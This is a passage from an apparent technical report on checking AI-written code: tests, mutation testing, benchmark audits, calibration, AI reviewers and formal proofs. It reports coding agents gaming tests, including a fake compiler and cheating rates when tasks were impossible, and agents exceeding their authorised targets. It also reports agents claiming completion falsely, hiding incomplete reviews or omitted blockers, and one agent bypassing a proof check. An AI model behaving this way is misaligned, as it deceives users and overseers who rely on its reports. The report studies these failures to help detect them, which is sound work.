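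In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of random inputs in search of one that breaks it. One rule for the deletion job might be "never delete an account opened in the past two years". The tool would try accounts with ordinary dates, future dates and empty dates, and would soon find that the job deletes a day-old account whose owner has never signed in. The developer doesn't have to think of testing empty dates. They also don't have to decide exactly what "inactive" means, because this rule holds under any sensible definition.

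This is useful when an agent writes both the code and the tests, since a person can check a one-sentence rule more easily than fifty examples. But someone has to choose the rule, and an agent that has misread the task might choose one that its code obeys, such as "never delete an account with a sign-in in the past two years". The code might still break a rule written by a person who knows the customers, such as "never delete an account that uploaded a picture this week". The generated accounts are also deliberately odd, so the number of passes doesn't give a failure rate for real customers.

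Mutation testing checks whether tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the code, puts a small fault in each, and runs the tests on these "mutants". At least one test should fail for each mutant.

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one test / mutants that behave differently from the original

The agent's first test for the deletion job had two accounts, one last used three years ago and the other last week. If a tool changes the cut-off from two years to one, the job still deletes the first account and keeps the second, so the test passes and the mutant survives. The test would catch the change if it also included accounts last used 23 and 25 months ago.

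An agent can quickly write many tests that run every line of the code but check very little. A low mutation score reveals this without anyone having to read all the tests. A high score doesn't show that the tests check for the correct behavior, because tests based on the wrong meaning of "inactive" could catch every mutant of code based on the same meaning.

A third approach is to run the code alongside a reference implementation, another program that does the same job, and check every case where their results differ. A company replacing an old program can use the old one as the reference. The photo company has no old program, but if its support staff used to close idle accounts by hand, the developer could run the job on an old copy of the database and compare the results with the accounts the staff closed. The staff would have kept a paying customer's account, so the comparison could expose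 the misreading. A reference written by the same agent from the same instruction probably wouldn't expose it, because the agent is likely to misread "inactive" again.

### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Most evidence about wrong code that passes its tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a patch. The patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests, including those the developers added when they fixed the problem.

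*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests were wrong. The researchers extrapolated from a sample they checked by hand, in which they confirmed 22 wrong patches. Running every other test the developers had written would have caught only half of these.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to help write stronger tests for the whole benchmark. The model first wrote new tests, including tests for fix-related lines that no test had run. Then, in a form of mutation testing, it wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and wrote further tests to catch them.

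Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the new ones. The patches all came from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

Mutation testing helped much more than running extra lines did. The first new tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 problems. Tests aimed at lines that had not been run raised this to 198, and the mutation tests, which were based on wrong patches, raised it to 251.

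The 20% figure may be somewhat too high, because Yu and colleagues based their tests on the developers' own fix, and a correct patch can work differently. They found tests that required details of that fix in 53 problems and corrected them by hand. If those problems are excluded instead, there are 1,683 failures, or 15% of the patches.

Whether some of the remaining failures count as faults depends on what the code was supposed to do. In one problem, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests had used only text passwords, and a company whose passwords are always text would never notice the fault. But most of the failures look more serious. Of 100 failing patches that Yu and colleagues examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

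Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best models' scores rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. With about 30% of the tasks broken, a score of 80% must include passes on some broken tasks. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

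### Would the maintainers merge it?

Maintainers can reject code that works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five AI models as if they were reviewing them in real life. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

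The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

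Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the reported problem, so a rejected patch wasn't necessarily wrong. The 68% acceptance rate for the human fixes also shows how much reviewers differ, since other maintainers had accepted all of them. METR gave the models one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments and try again. METR therefore concludes only that the models' test scores overstated how useful the patches were as submitted, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable ones.

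Newer models have scored higher than the models in both studies. The most recent model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, and Yu's patches all date from 2025 or earlier. Today's agents probably write fewer wrong patches for these problems. METR found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only the leading model of each period.

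Weak tests are less likely to disappear. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems than SWE-bench Verified, but its tests are no better. When Yu and colleagues applied stronger tests, scores fell by an average of 16 points on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, compared with 15 on SWE-bench Verified.

### When the program gets larger

SWE-bench problems are small; the human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. But agents now write whole programs. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs from scratch, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

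The agents got a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. Zhao and colleagues then ran hidden tests that combined the features, as a real user would. For a database, one visible test might check joining two tables and another might check grouping results, while a hidden test does both in one request. The specification also required the combinations, so a program that met it would pass both the visible and the hidden tests.

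gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features couldn't share information. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden pass rates.

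The gap grew with program size. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test but no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, and some large programs were easy to divide into parts.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap "reward hacking", the usual term for pursuing a measured score at the expense of the real goal. The term makes the gap sound more deliberate than it usually was. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose parts didn't work together. Hidden tests that combine features are also harder to pass. If each of three features works in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all three work in only 73% of cases.

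Showing the agents some combined tests cut the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but raised it for a C compiler by 25 points. More visible tests can show an agent what is missing, but may not help if the agent can't build it.

Stronger models had smaller gaps. The best-known models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, no longer lead, so today's gaps are probably smaller for programs of the same size. But people also give newer agents larger programs to build.

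### Agents that work for the tests

Some agents cheat by altering the tests or writing code that passes them without doing the task. In one SpecBench run, an agent produced a fake compiler that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run kept the fake because it selected versions by their visible test scores. A developer who looked only at those scores would have made the same choice.

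How often agents game tests depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) found test gaming in all three commercial coding agents it studied, and it was far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones. Anthropic's newer reasoning models gamed tests less often than its older ones.

The rates are highest on coding tasks that can't be completed honestly, where an agent should say it can't succeed. The figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, and those for Opus 4.7 come from the technology site All Things How.

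| Anthropic model | Cheated, no special instruction | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

These percentages could come from as few as 40 attempts per condition. If so, the 7.5-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in the first column is a difference of three attempts. The instruction's effect on Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss even with so few attempts. All three models date from the first half of 2026, and ordinary tasks give an agent much less reason to cheat than these do.

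Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports how often models cheated on a large group of coding tasks used in training. Another model checked training episodes for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. Mythos 5.1 cheated this way and was rewarded in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models.

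Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. On the tasks Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, the checking model flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Some of these attempts may have been harmless, since Anthropic says that whether such behaviour is bad often depends on the context. Still, the low rate of successful cheating partly reflects how well Anthropic protected the answers. The rate could be higher than 0.06% at a company that leaves its tests and reference solutions where the agent can find them.

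OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a related result. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The result measures whether an agent stays within its permissions rather than whether it games tests, but both concern what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly.

Developers can lower the risk of an agent gaming the tests by stating the task clearly, telling the agent not to game them, and using a newer model. AI companies can also stop rewarding the behaviour in training. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for operating a computer's graphical interface either rewarded such shortcuts or allowed them, and removed those environments from future training for now. It has not yet reported how much this helps.

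### Independent, hidden and tied to requirements

The photo company could get much better evidence from a few tests if someone other than the agent wrote them. Before the agent starts, a colleague who deals with customers could list what the job must and must not do, and a second developer could write tests from that list without seeing the agent's code.

| Requirement | Test | Mistake it would expose |
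|---|---|---|
| Keep accounts that still upload pictures | Old sign-in, upload yesterday | Judging activity by sign-ins alone |
| Keep accounts with a paid subscription | Old sign-in, no uploads, fee paid | The same misreading |
| Keep new accounts | Opened yesterday, no sign-in yet | Treating an empty date as 1970 |
| Delete an account's pictures with the account | Count the files left on the disk | Leaving personal pictures behind |

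These four tests would catch more of the job's known faults than thousands of tests based on last_login. They also avoid trust laundering, since they don't depend on the agent's own assumptions. If a test fails, the developer can see which promise to customers the job would break.

The agent should see the requirements but not all of the tests. When a hidden test fails, the developer can tell the agent which requirement its code broke without showing it the test. Repeated feedback still gives the agent some information about the hidden tests, so the developer should save a few of them for a single final check. The hidden tests should also be kept on a server that the agent can't reach, because models in training often searched for answers.

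Hidden tests are fair only if the requirements cover everything they check. Several faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro came from hidden tests that required details nobody had told the model about. If the photo company's test required a particular wording in the job's log that the requirements didn't mention, it would fail a working job that used different wording, and the developer might start to ignore failures.

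Hidden tests also miss some cheating. According to Zhao and colleagues, *EvilGenie* found that language-model judges detected it better than hidden tests did.

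## Model confidence, agents' reports and AI reviewers

Besides running tests, a developer can look at the model's confidence in its code, the agent's report on its work, and another model's review of the change. Language models produce these signals in minutes, but the signals help the developer only if they differ between good and bad code.

### When 90% turns out to be 70%

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) borrow the idea of calibration from weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a model's confidence is calibrated if 70% of the outputs it rates at 70% are correct. Developers would reach calibrated trust much more easily with such a model.

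To measure calibration, researchers sort outputs into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's confidence with its results:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all outputs × |share right − average confidence|)

The Brier score compares confidence with the result for each output separately, counting a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

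Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score. If a model gives each of 100 outputs a 90% chance of being right and 70 of them are, its calibration error is 0.20. Each right output adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25. If the model had given each output 70%, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score 0.21.

But a developer who sees 70% next to every output still doesn't know which ones to read. A more useful model would give different outputs different ratings.

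| Confidence in 100 outputs, of which 70 are right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for 50 (45 right), 50% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 |

With the ratings in the last row, a developer who read only the lower-rated half of the outputs would see 25 of the 30 wrong ones. Researchers call the ability to separate right outputs from wrong ones "discrimination". They often measure it as the chance that a random right output has a higher rating than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. This chance is about 0.74 in the last row and 0.5 for a model that rates every output the same.

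### Likely text and correct code

A language model writes code in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates a probability for each. The simplest measure of confidence is the average of these probabilities. Spiess and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 and two other early models. When the average for a line of code was above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time, though this was higher than the overall pass rate of about a third.

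Other measures, such as asking the model to rate its own answer, were inconsistent, and few did better than giving every output the average success rate. Spiess and colleagues then used past results to rescale the confidence, which cut the average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03. Some of that improvement didn't help distinguish correct code from incorrect code, because rescaling a poor measure moves every rating close to the average, as in the second row of the table. The corrections also didn't always transfer between tasks. One that worked for completing lines made the ratings misleading for writing whole functions.

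Token probabilities describe how predictable the text is. A new variable could have any of a dozen sensible names, so each name has a low probability even though none is a mistake. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether such probabilities help people find errors. They asked 30 programmers to correct three flawed pieces of AI code: one without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens other programmers had tended to edit.

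Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit. Programmers took 8.6 minutes on average with the edit-based highlights, compared with 9.6 with the probability highlights (p = 0.003) and 9.3 with none (p = 0.066). The number of tests the code passed did not differ significantly, and a ten-minute limit cut many attempts short.

The edit-based highlights relied on corrections that nine other programmers had already made to the same code, which a real tool would not have. On one task, changing only the highlighted tokens would produce code that passed the tests but mishandled an unusual input. Three of the nine programmers who had these highlights on that task made this mistake, about the same proportion as without them, but they submitted their code sooner.

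### Agents that expect to succeed

An agent may take hundreds of steps, so a developer needs an estimate for the whole task rather than for each token. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of late 2025 attempt 100 SWE-bench Pro problems. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work started and again after seeing the finished patch.

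| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly, with discrimination between 0.53 and 0.64 before the copy had seen the patch and between 0.51 and 0.58 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from what makes the task hard, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The copies could read the project but not run it, and an agent that could run the code might judge it better.

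Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from faulty tests, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. But even if faulty tests had rejected 30 correct patches from each model, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the models' own estimates.

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about the same amount whether the run went on to succeed or fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found instead that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Neither study supports using changes in a model's confidence to decide when to stop a run early. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models made fairly rational decisions given their estimates, so the main problem was the estimates themselves.

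Newer results are similar. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average, but by less when they had more information. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) reports security calibration errors three to four times as large for code inside a full project as for isolated functions. The models it studied include the older GPT-4o-mini.

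In the earlier worked example, where a wrong output took ten hours to repair, code was worth accepting only above about 97% confidence. Gemini failed 78% of the tasks, although its average confidence estimate before starting was above that threshold.

A model trained to predict failure may do so better than one that is simply asked about it. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes a critic model that scores a run in progress, so that a low score can stop the run or start a new attempt. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) proposes a gate that compares a step's estimated chance of success with a threshold. Success here means that the code runs without an error, so the account-deletion job could meet that standard while deleting the wrong accounts.

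### What agents write about their own work

Developers seldom ask an agent for a probability, but most runs end with a written report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 of these reports with records of the agents' work. The reports came from the open-source developers' sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim about the work was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 13% had three or more such claims.

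Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but had sent it to a different branch (a separate line of work in the repository) from the one the pull request used. In another, the agent reported that a fix was live and healthy when the healthy service was still running the old version. The tests and the healthy service were real, so spot-checking them would have reassured a developer.

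Fixing these problems took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only the problems users noticed. Users who unknowingly built on a false claim may have lost much more.

An agent's report can also overstate how much the agent has read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 models to review sets of files containing planted defects. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line found only in that file.

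| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Left files out and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Left files out without mentioning it | 19% | 42% |
| Left files out but claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Agents missed the most defects in runs where they admitted that their review was incomplete, but readers of those reviews knew to look further. A false claim of completeness is more dangerous because it gives readers a reason to stop checking. Requiring agents to hand parts of the work to helper agents made them more likely to open every file, but didn't make them more honest about the reviews they still left incomplete.

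The scenarios were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model, o3, by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still left the reader misinformed in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

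OpenAI has since found a related problem in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception" in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

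An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the report contains no sentence to check. If the photo company's agent could not reach the disk that holds the pictures, it might write only the code that deletes account records and report that part accurately. To catch the omission, the developer would have to remember that the job was also supposed to delete the pictures.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents built other agents, the record didn't support nine of the final reports, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. By the 3/n rule, 21 cases with no contradictions still allow an error rate of up to about 14%, but a developer can reasonably spend most of their checking time on claims of success.

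Software can do some of that checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's recorded actions. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Some of the gap may be because the detector's instructions included the researchers' own categories of unfaithful claim, while the one-line request gave no definitions.

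Even a perfect detector would only check whether an agent's report matches its work, so it would miss harmful code that the agent describes accurately. For example, an agent could correctly report that "the job deletes accounts with no sign-in for two years" when some of those accounts belong to paying customers, whose pictures would be deleted too.

### What an AI reviewer gets to see

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and points out possible faults, usually in comments attached to particular lines. It judges finished code, unlike the classifiers that approve an agent's actions. GitHub reports that more than one in five code reviews on its platform now involves an agent (cited in Osmani, *Agentic Code Review*, 2026).

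OpenAI's CriticGPT, from June 2024, was an early model for pointing out mistakes in generated code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and didn't suit everyday use. Most earlier attempts at AI review gave the model only the diff, perhaps with a little surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI also let it read the whole repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further.

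The deletion job shows why access matters.

| What the reviewer gets | What it could then notice |
|---|---|
| The diff | The code turns an empty sign-in date into zero |
| The rest of the repository | Pictures are stored separately, so the job leaves them on the disk |
| A practice database and permission to run the job | The job selects an account opened yesterday |
| The company's promises to customers | The job deletes accounts that people are paying for |

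More comments are not always better, because someone has to check each one. Trębacz and colleagues weigh a comment roughly like this:

value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose catching a fault saves an hour, checking an AI reviewer's comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. If 40% of comments are right, each saves an average of 24 − 10 − 3 = 11 minutes. If only 15% are right, each loses about five minutes on average, and developers would be sensible to turn the reviewer off.

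OpenAI therefore chose to miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms. This choice suits a small tool better than a job that deletes customers' accounts, where even a 15% chance of a real fault would justify ten minutes of checking. Teams can change the balance by giving the reviewer different instructions for different parts of a project.

### The faults left after a clean review

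Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, and an AI reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Good | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The reviewer wrongly flags just one good change in ten, but good changes are so much more common than faulty ones that only 40% of its flags are correct. Of the 850 changes it doesn't flag, 40 are faulty, so a clean review lowers the chance that a change is faulty from 10% to about 5%.

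In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This lets the team dismiss the 90 false alarms, but they can find the 40 missed faults only if somebody also reads some of the changes the tool didn't flag.

The team could add a second reviewer with the same error rates. If its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 24 (60%) of the remaining 40 faults and leaves 16. It would also wrongly flag about 81 more good changes, so only 24 of its 105 new flags would be correct. If it misses exactly the same faults as the first reviewer, all 40 remain.

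### Reviewers that share the author's mistakes

Nearly half of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. OpenAI's coding agent and reviewer also used the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by the agent. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of pull request.

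The figures don't show how many of the comments were correct. An author may follow a mistaken comment because an agent can make the change in a minute, or ignore a correct one because it is trivial. More importantly, the figures leave out the faults the reviewer missed.

OpenAI also measured how often the reviewer missed faults that people had confirmed. The reviewer found fewer of these faults in the agent's code than in people's, and its performance on the agent's code fell faster when it had less computation. Faults in generated code may be harder to find, or the reviewer may tend to miss some of the same kinds of faults as the agent. The test probably understates any such overlap, because the confirmed faults came from comments by an earlier AI reviewer, so a fault that both generations of model overlook would not have been included.

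The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since each model judged patches whose results were known. When simply told to review the patch, the models gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being right. Telling them to search for bugs first lowered that share to 45%. One failed patch, a one-line change, got an 85% chance in the ordinary review. It got 25% in the bug-hunting review, where the model found that another function would still drop the new information.

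Looking for bugs more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch, and did not always help the models tell good patches from bad ones. GPT's ratings fell by nearly the same amount for both, about 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. Claude's and Gemini's ratings fell further for bad patches than for good ones, but with so few patches this could be chance.

Models' favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. On a sample of 25, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often across the whole study, so some of the difference was justified.

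A model from another company may still be less independent than it seems. Before the work started, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. These were forecasts rather than reviews, but a team that took the models' agreement as confirmation would usually have been wrong.

Reviewers also miss faults simply because they haven't read the relevant code. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents reported a planted defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it, and 2% of the time when they had not. A team can check what a reviewer read, without judging the review itself, by having its software list the files the reviewer opened.

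Teams can measure how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting faults in practice changes, much as mutation testing plants faults in code to check its tests. If each reviewer misses 40% of the planted faults and their misses are independent, about 16% will get past both. If 35% get past both, the second reviewer adds very little. The planted faults should include misunderstandings of the task as well as coding mistakes.

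## Formal proof that code meets its specification

Tests of the account-deletion job cover only the accounts somebody tried. A formal proof can cover every account the database could hold, but it shows only that the code follows a rule someone has written in logic.

Formal verification has four parts:

1. A specification states, in logic, what the code may assume about its input (the precondition) and what must be true of its output (the postcondition).
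2. The code does the work.
3. A proof shows, step by step, that the output satisfies the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition.
4. A checker accepts the proof if every step follows from the rules of logic, and otherwise rejects it.

A language model can write the first three. Nobody has to trust the model's proof, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote it. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it takes enormous effort, so the checker can be a fairly small program.

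### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method is supposed to sort the list a and return the result as b:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line is the postcondition. It requires that, for any two positions in b, the earlier number is no larger than the later one. The code always returns an empty list, which has no two positions to compare. This is a complete proof that the postcondition holds for every input, and Dafny would be right to accept it.

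The specification doesn't require the output to contain the input's numbers. Requiring a and b to contain the same numbers would still allow a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. Each number has to appear as many times in the output as in the input, which takes one more line:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

With both lines, each input has only one possible output, so any program that Dafny accepts really does sort.

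A real sort needs a longer proof. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already handled. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout a loop. Here the invariant is that the numbers handled so far are in order and none is missing. It is true at the start, when no numbers have been handled, and each insertion keeps it true. It is therefore still true when the program has handled the whole list, whatever its length.

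### How a model repairs a proof

Verus adds specifications like Dafny's to programs in Rust, a language common in systems software. Dafny and Verus pass the claim to a solver, a program that searches for a proof automatically, and the author adds invariants and other hints when the solver gets stuck. In Lean and a similar tool called Rocq, the author writes the steps of the proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks them. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) note in *SWE-Proof* that a solver is faster but leaves the author with no recourse when it runs out of time.

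A model usually runs the checker, reads which claim failed and on which line, changes something and tries again. If its invariant for insertion sort covered the order of the numbers but not whether any were missing, Dafny would report that it could not prove the second postcondition, which indicates roughly what to add.

A verification error doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. In an example from *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), two lists had the same length and the same number in every position, but Dafny did not prove that they were equal until it was given a few lines stating these facts.

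Sometimes the easiest way to remove an error is to weaken the specification or avoid the check. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents building verified security software, one of which bypassed a weak check and reported success. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Whoever runs the checker therefore has to reject proofs that contain "sorry" or new axioms.

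### From twenty person-years to ninety minutes

Before AI, formal proof took too much work for most projects. seL4, the core of an operating system, took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software has stayed rare more because of the labour of writing proofs by hand than because of any limit of the theory.

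Models have greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For software, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave models 12,504 specifications, mostly for small programs, and asked for code with proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write whole projects with many interdependent files and prove them correct. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) asked agents to prove properties of the designs of real systems.

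| Benchmark | Date | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | September 2025 | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Ye and colleagues | August 2026 | 27 of 43 projects (63%), in Lean |
| *TLAPS-Bench* | November 2026 | 31 of 70 targets (44%) |

The last two rows give the best result of any model tested. Bursuc's three rates come from different sets of problems, so they don't show how much harder Lean is than Dafny.

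In Ye's benchmark, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications. Projects averaged 63 specifications each, so if the agent's failures had been independent, it would almost never have completed a project. It completed 27 projects because its failures clustered, typically where several specifications depended on the same few invariants that it never found. Some of the other agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, and newer models would probably do better.

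Of the specifications this agent failed to prove, 14% failed because the grader rejected the proof as cheating. The grader started with a fresh version of the project and copied in only the parts that agents were allowed to write, so an agent could not gain anything by editing the specifications.

### Proofs about real libraries

The largest project on existing software is OSS-Verify, a collaboration between Anthropic and the company Theorem. It builds on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that passes each input to the library.

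OSS-Verify compiles a library and its harness into one program, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generates the claim that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB, and Claude writes a proof for Rocq to check. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the claim for the patched version. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 libraries. Lim and colleagues add that the proofs cover 239 harnesses and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes trigger.

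The proofs are too long for people to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

Lim and colleagues object that a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way. They built a small library that returns stored data in pieces. If 64 bytes are stored and a program asks for 40 twice, the library should return only the remaining 24 the second time. But it compares the second request with the total of 64, so it reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. A harness that reads only once never triggers the bug, and the proof that the harness cannot crash is correct despite the bug in the library.

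They propose harnesses that turn each input into an arbitrary sequence of permitted calls, so that a proof covers every program that uses the library properly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges rather than finished proofs, because reasoning about call sequences of any length is harder.

Some agent-written proofs show more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that many Claude Code agents, working in parallel, verified xv6, a small teaching operating system.

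### The specification gap

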